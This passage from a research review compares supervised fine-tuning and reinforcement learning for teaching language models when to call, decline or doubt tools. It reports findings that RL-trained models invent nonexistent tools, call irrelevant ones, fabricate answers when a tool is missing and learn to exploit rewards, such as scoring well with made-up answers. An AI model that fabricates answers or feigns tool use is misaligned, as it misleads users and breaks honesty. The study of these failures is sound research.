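Adding the right examples accounted for 19 of the 21 points gained on *When2Call*. But SFT also reduced the number of correct calls elsewhere, while preference optimisation preserved them and did much better on BFCL cases with irrelevant tools. Showing the model wrong responses therefore seems to help it tell cases apart. The pairs of right and wrong responses came from a fixed set, so this result supports using negative examples but doesn't show whether trial and error helps. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses the same data to test a form of SFT that adds constraints on individual examples, but it also compares this with preference methods rather than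 with trial and error.

Training with RL doesn't guarantee a good score on this benchmark. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model trained with SFT and then with RL on whole conversations, using a checklist for completing the task. The model chose correctly in 43.8 per cent of cases. When it had no tool available, it still called one 75.4 per cent of the time.

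Rewarding the decision itself had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The rate of calls to nonexistent tools fell from 41.5 to 5.7 per cent, but the rate of made-up direct answers rose from 17.1 to 24.8 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 69.4 to 72.5 per cent. The share of wrong decisions that the model made with high confidence also rose, from 34.5 to 70.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then changed the reward to favour confidence in right decisions over confidence in wrong ones, which raised accuracy to 80.8 per cent.

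Some evidence suggests that RL can make models overuse tools on questions they could answer alone. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers and found that they called tools more and more as training went on. They ended up making more calls than a correct answer should require, even by a generous estimate that the researchers had derived from fine-tuned versions of the same models.

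The main comparisons differ as follows:

| Study | Setup | Result | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Four models, 1.5–7B; the same 4,000 tasks for SFT and RL | RL ahead overall on three models, level on one; split two to two on declining irrelevant tools | 60 attempts per task for RL; SFT examples that harmed the 7B model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B; SFT, RL and mixtures | RL 77.1, SFT 69.8, best mixture 78.5 | 500 examples for SFT, 5,000 tasks for RL; SFT version chosen on the test set |
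| *One Policy Is Enough* | Three models, 4–8B; chemistry questions | SFT alone ahead of RL alone; SFT then RL best at choosing tools | Reward ignores the answer; every question needs tools |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B; the same 27,000 trajectories | RL 79.1, SFT 73.7 | Both methods train on one turn at a time |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Four models, SFT with and without recoveries | Large gains in recovery for three models, none for one without the list | No RL; GPT-5 writes, simulates and grades |
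| Ross and colleagues | 4B and 8B models; SFT and preference optimisation | Most of the gain comes from examples of asking and declining | No RL; different data for the two methods |
| Chu and colleagues | 11B model; card game and navigation | RL improves under new rules, SFT gets worse | No tools; RL starts after SFT; unvaried instructions |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B; mathematics, then other reasoning | SFT matches RL when it sees as many attempts | No tools; best examples come mostly from the RL model |

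## What trial-and-error learning rewards, and what it leaves untaught

RL beat SFT in most of the direct comparisons, but it didn't reliably make models better at declining a tool. This may be partly because, with an outcome-only reward, a tool call matters only if it changes the chance of being right. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects the frequency of tool use in an idealised version of RL.

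### How outcomes shape the frequency of calls

Take a single question that the model attempts many times. Let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those attempts and *D* the success rate of the others. As training proceeds, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where *t* measures the amount of training. Tool use grows if attempts with the tool succeed more often than attempts without it, and shrinks if they succeed less often. The factor *I*(1 − *I*) is close to zero when hardly any attempts use the tool, so a model that rarely calls it learns about its value slowly.

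In this idealised model, training makes every correct attempt more probable relative to every wrong one, by the same factor *e*<sup>*t*</sup>. After enough training only correct attempts remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. At the start, a fraction *I*₀*C*₀ of all attempts was correct with the tool and a fraction (1 − *I*₀)*D*₀ was correct without it. The final share of attempts that use the tool is therefore

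$$I_\infty = \frac{I_0 C_0}{I_0 C_0 + (1-I_0)D_0}$$

Suppose half of the attempts use the tool, and 40 per cent of those succeed, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Of 100 attempts, 20 succeed with the tool and 30 without it, so the final share of attempts that use the tool is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Although the tool made success much less likely, its use falls by only 10 percentage points, because once all the remaining attempts are correct, *C* − *D* is zero.

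If *C*₀ equals *D*₀, the final share equals the initial one, so an outcome-only reward doesn't discourage a needless but harmless call.

The formula also shows how training can leave a useful tool mostly unused. Suppose the model opens the carrier's tracking page in 1 per cent of attempts and then gives the right delivery date 90 per cent of the time, while its guesses are right 10 per cent of the time. After training, it opens the page in only about 8 per cent of attempts. In the rest, it repeats a date that it first guessed by luck and has since memorised, which doesn't help with the next parcel.

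### Similar accuracy, different habits

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on three sets of 2,000 examples. The model could zoom in on part of an image or run Python code. In one set, the examples with tools had a single call each, in another two or three, and in the last four or more. A quarter of each set used no tools. All three copies then went through the same RL, with a reward only for the right answer. The results in per cent, with the average length of the reasoning before each call in the examples, were:

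| Calls per example | Tool use before RL | Tool use after RL | Accuracy after RL, with tools | Accuracy after RL, without tools | Reasoning before each call (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 623 |
| Two or three | 58.5 | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 302 |
| Four or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 161 |

The three models are almost equally accurate with tools, so accuracy alone would not show how differently they behave. The model trained on single calls used a tool on three quarters of the questions but was no more accurate with tools than without them. The other two did better without tools.

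*D* and *C* can be estimated roughly from results before RL, using the accuracy without tools as *D* and working out *C* from the overall accuracy. The formula then predicts final shares of about 68, 46 and 28 per cent. Tool use did fall in the models trained on longer examples, as predicted, but by much more than the formula implies. With twice as much RL, the model trained on four or more calls used tools on only 0.12 per cent of questions. A likely reason is that a real model uses the same weights for every question, so failed calls on some questions make calls less likely on others, including some where they would help.

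Hu and colleagues suspect that the amount of reasoning before each call was the deciding factor. In one case, the model mistook a company's revenue from 4G for its total revenue, so its code divided by the wrong number. To test the idea, they kept only the 320 examples with the most reasoning per call from the set with four or more calls, and repeated them to keep the amount of training text about the same. After RL, accuracy was 69.8 per cent instead of 66.2. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4, so the extra reasoning may account for less than half of the gain. In another test, halving the reasoning lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 65.9 per cent, although that version also repeated the rest of each example twice as often.

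With the filtered examples, access to tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. The improvement came mostly from better use of the tools. GPT-6.1-Sol judged that the model used the results of its code correctly 71.3 per cent of the time on one set of maths questions, up from 41.9 per cent. On the same set, however, the share of justified first calls fell from 62.5 to 46.9 per cent, while on another set it rose from 18.2 to 43.8 per cent.

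### Less harm from calls, little more benefit

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the good and bad effects of calls. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 questions about images, with a tool for cropping and zooming and an outcome-only reward. They tested each model with and without the tool throughout training. The difference in accuracy breaks down as follows:

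$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} = (\text{call gain} - \text{call harm}) + (\text{other gain} - \text{other harm})$$

Call gain is the share of questions that the model fails without the tool but gets right after calling it. Call harm is the share it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. The other two terms cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it, an effect that Paturi and colleagues also observed.

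Most of the improvement did not depend on the tool. By the researchers' measure, 70 per cent of the change in one model and 78 per cent in the other also appeared when the tool was absent. RL training without any tool produced nearly the same accuracy on questions answered directly. The harm from having the tool fell steadily in both models, but the gain from calls levelled off in one and declined in the other. Calls helped more with questions the models had failed at the start, but hardly more with those they still couldn't answer without the tool.

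The researchers then examined 370 questions that the weaker model failed both before and after training, with or without the tool. The model had made no call in 271 of them. The researchers inspected 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If the sample is representative, about 60 per cent of the 370 failures involved a missed call. In the 99 cases where the model did call the tool, it cropped the wrong part of the image 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. In the other ten, the detail was still too hard to make out.

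This may be partly because GRPO gives the model no learning signal when every attempt at a question fails, so the model can't learn that a tool call might have helped. Calls that spoil a right answer are easier to unlearn, because other attempts at the same question succeed.

### Calls triggered by irrelevant cues

A model can also learn to make harmless tool calls in response to the wrong features of a question. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematical problems, for which it had Python. They added a meaningless tag, such as a made-up web index number, to every factual question. After training, they put the same tag on school mathematics problems, and the search rate rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. Accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it.

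One harmful cue was an instruction about the format of the answer. It raised the search rate on harder problems from 1.7 to 23.4 per cent, and accuracy was 48.8 per cent with the instruction and 57.4 per cent without it. When the researchers instead put Python-related tags on the mathematical problems in training, they hardly increased Python calls on factual questions. The model had learned to answer factual questions with search but had made little progress in mathematics, so the researchers suggest that such shortcuts form mainly around tools the model uses well.

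*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that the benefit of visual tools came from a minority of the attempts that used them. In many others, the model ignored the returned image or made calls in an incoherent order. The paper hypothesizes that outcome-only RL reinforces both habits.

### Better at using tools, worse at doing without

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL increases tool hallucination. They wrote two sets of 296 requests, and each request required one particular tool. In the first test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, for example to find a restaurant's address, but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to state that the necessary tool is missing. Inventing a tool, calling the irrelevant one and making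 up an answer all count as hallucinations.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require several tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and another called tools directly. They also tried two remedies on the version with reasoning. The hallucination rates are in per cent, and the last column is the average reward on held-out tasks like those in training:

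| Version | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The version with reasoning became better at using tools. Its score on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

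Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise in hallucination is associated more with the reasoning step than with RL itself, since the two RL versions otherwise had the same setup. But the version without reasoning also learned much less, gaining 0.06 in reward compared with 0.23, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning to use tools more readily and skilfully. Practice with tools doesn't fully explain the rise, though, because RL on school mathematics without any tools also raised both hallucination rates.

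DPO trained the model to report that a tool was missing rather than invent one, and to make a correct call rather than refuse when the tool was available. The model lost about half of the reward it had gained through RL, and it still hallucinated more than it had before any training.

The increase is much smaller in larger models. The researchers compared ordinary and reasoning versions of several released models. For Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, the rate with no tool was 1.0 per cent for the ordinary version and 4.4 per cent for the reasoning version. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 15.5 and 21.3 per cent. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models, the rates were 10.8 and 17.6 per cent with no tool, and 33.8 and 42.6 per cent with an irrelevant one. The ordinary and reasoning versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

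A more recent paper, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), connects the finding to a wider failure of reasoning models to abstain when they should, but it doesn't repeat the experiment on newer models. However, models can be skilled with tools without hallucinating them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably avoided doing so in the missing-tool tasks of Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

### When calls stop being valid

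RL can also leave a model unable to write a tool call. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. A model received a positive reward only if it completed the whole exchange. Direct RL lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.5 per cent to zero and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5 to 1.5 per cent.

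The failure began with control tokens, the special markers that open a tool call or end the model's turn. RL made some of these markers too probable, and at first they turned up in the middle of ordinary replies. Later, the smaller model often opened a call and immediately ended its turn. It could still use tools, however. On another benchmark that required a different call format, the collapsed model scored 24.8 per cent, close to the untrained model's 26.0. On the same benchmark in the format used in training, it scored zero, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model.

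The researchers prevented the collapse by alternating RL with SFT. Whenever all of a model's attempts at a task failed, they added the correct solution to the examples for the next round of SFT, so the model received guidance on the tasks where GRPO had nothing to reinforce. This raised the smaller model's score to 20.0 per cent and the larger model's to 23.3 per cent. In a second version, the models also trained on a language model's written comments on their attempts. The smaller model then scored 25.8 per cent and the larger 19.5 per cent.

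Other ways of adding supervision were less reliable. A single round of SFT before RL brought the smaller model to 17.3 per cent, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed. Mixing correct solutions into the groups of attempts during RL left the models at 1.5 per cent and zero. The researchers attribute this to training on text the model was unlikely to write itself.

Alternating the two methods made the smaller model less flexible. With the unfamiliar call format, it scored 8.8 per cent, or 12.0 with the comments, less than half the untrained model's score. Even in the familiar format, it did worse on the new tools than before training. Both models are tiny by current standards and the training set was small, so the study shows one way RL can fail, but not how often larger models fail like this.

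### Charging for calls and paying for them

Developers can change the reward so that it takes account of the calls themselves. Suppose the model can answer a question without a tool. Attempts would score as follows under four designs:

| Reward | Right, no call | Right, one needless call | Wrong, no call | Wrong, one needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for a right answer with a call | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
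| Penalty of 0.5 for each needless call | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bonus only on questions that need a tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even a small bonus or penalty for calling a tool can have a large effect. If the model gets all eight attempts right and half of them include a call, a bonus of 0.1 gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On easy questions, the bonus is the only thing the model learns from, which may help explain why models often end up calling tools almost always or almost never.

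**Penalties.** In the idealised model, charging a price *c* for using the tool changes the growth rate of tool use to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D-c)$$

When training applies a fixed penalty to each tool call, tool use grows only if the gain in success exceeds the penalty. An agent can use the same rule to decide when a call is worth making. But as the model gets better at answering the question directly, the gain shrinks, and the penalty eventually discourages the call. The model should stop calling a tool for sums it has learned to do, but it should keep looking up delivery dates, because a date it has memorised may have changed.

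Yang and colleagues penalised only unnecessary calls. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, assessed every call, and each one it labelled unnecessary incurred a penalty of 0.5. On the school mathematics problems with the misleading tag, the search rate fell from 40.1 to 0.2 per cent and accuracy rose from 83.0 to 92.8 per cent. These calls were easy to assess, since a web search is plainly unnecessary for such problems. The test was whether a competent model could manage without the tool, so a weak model could be penalised for a calculator call that it needed.

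*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* instead estimated what the model itself could do from large groups of its attempts, and balanced correctness against the number of tool calls. On maths problems, this reduced tool use by 66.7 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7 per cent for one with 32 billion, without lowering accuracy.

For longer tasks, some extra calls are reasonable. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget *B* based on the number of calls in a reference solution and subtracts

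$$\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}$$

for *n* calls, where α sets the strength of the penalty. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so nine calls cost 0.5α. Another part of the reward gives credit for each reference call that the model makes, which by itself encourages it to make as many calls as possible. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The weakness of a budget is that the reference may reflect what its author needed, which is the same problem that demonstrations have.

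**Bonuses for tool calls** are meant to correct underuse, but they also encourage calls on questions the model can already answer. When Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that included a call, the weaker model called the tool much more often, both on questions it could answer alone and on those it couldn't. Call gain and call harm both rose. The stronger model, which had prior training with the tool, changed little. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), ordinary RL drove tool use towards zero while accuracy improved. A similar bonus drove tool use towards 100 per cent but raised accuracy only modestly.

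*FaithEyes* (2026) found the opposite effect with a bonus for helpful calls that the model received only if its answer was right. Calls dropped almost to zero, and more of the remaining ones failed to run. According to the paper, the model got no bonus on hard questions however well it used the tool, so it had no incentive to make calls that ran. Scoring the calls separately from the answer prevented both problems. The results may differ because the other bonuses, which also required a right answer, rewarded the use of a tool, while this one depended on the share of calls that were helpful.

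Another option is to teach the model to use the tool first. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) began by rewarding only correct tool operation, such as zooming in on the right object or turning a rotated page upright. They then rewarded right answers, with no bonus for tool calls, and the model still used the tools increasingly often. When they combined both rewards in a single stage, the model frequently went back to reasoning in text alone. The idealised formula would suggest these results, because the first stage raises the success rate of attempts with the tool before outcomes start to determine how often the model uses it.

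**Rewards tied to need.** Mao and colleagues gave a bonus only on questions where their earlier test had shown that the tool helped. The model earned it by answering correctly after at least one call, with no failed calls. It lost points for making too many calls on any question. Of these designs, this one comes closest to rewarding the model for judging when it needs a tool, but it requires many attempts with and without tools before RL begins.

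Developers also need to distinguish rewarding a well-formed call from rewarding the decision to make it. ToolRL's reward can give credit for the right inputs even if the tool is wrong. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for inputs unless the tool is right, and none for input values unless the input names are right too. Replacing this reward with ToolRL's lowered accuracy on API-Bank from 72.2 to 65.3 per cent. But *MATCH* leaves examples with a direct answer out of the RL stage, and its reward penalises a missing call but not an extra one. This training can teach the model which tool to choose and what to enter, but it gives the model no reason to refrain from a call.

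### Reliable tools and solvable tasks

The idealised formula applies to any habit, including declining a task. If every training task is solvable and only right answers score, declining always scores 0. *C* is then zero, and so is the final share of attempts in which the agent declines. Training on solvable tasks therefore removes any habit of declining that the model began with.

This could explain much of what Yin and colleagues found. Their synthetic tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, and every school mathematics problem has an answer, so neither kind of training rewarded the model for admitting that it lacked a tool. Testing this explanation would require repeating the training with some impossible tasks included.

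Impossible tasks teach the model nothing if every response to them scores 0. *Synthesize and Reward* scores such tasks 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes one. That discourages invented tools, but a made-up answer without a call would also score 1. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded the decision to call. Their model invented fewer tools but made up more answers, so the reward also has to check what the agent tells the user.

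A wrong answer usually has to score less than declining, too. If both score 0, a guess can only help. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. An attempt with a chance *p* of success is then worth making if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 1, the agent should try whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *L* = 9, which may be more realistic for a payment the shop can't recover, it should try only if it is at least 90 per cent sure.

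The same reasoning applies to doubting a tool. If the tracking page is always right in training, attempts succeed equally often with or without a second check. A reward based only on the outcome therefore leaves the habit of checking unchanged, and a penalty on calls removes it. If the page is wrong in 5 per cent of tasks and a check always reveals the right date, checking raises the success rate by up to 5 percentage points. The habit then grows slowly, unless the penalty per call exceeds 0.05.

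False results in training are useful only if the agent can detect them. If a second search returns the same false value, the agent learns that checking is pointless. Even with detectable errors, a small amount of such training may not be enough, judging by its slight effect on the models of Yang, Song and colleagues.

How often tools return false results during training also affects what an agent learns. An agent trained with a tracking page that is wrong half the time may learn to check every page, which would waste calls on a page that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. To learn when to doubt a result, the agent needs training tasks where most results are correct and not worth checking, and where some of the false ones contain a visible sign of error, such as a delivery date before the order date.
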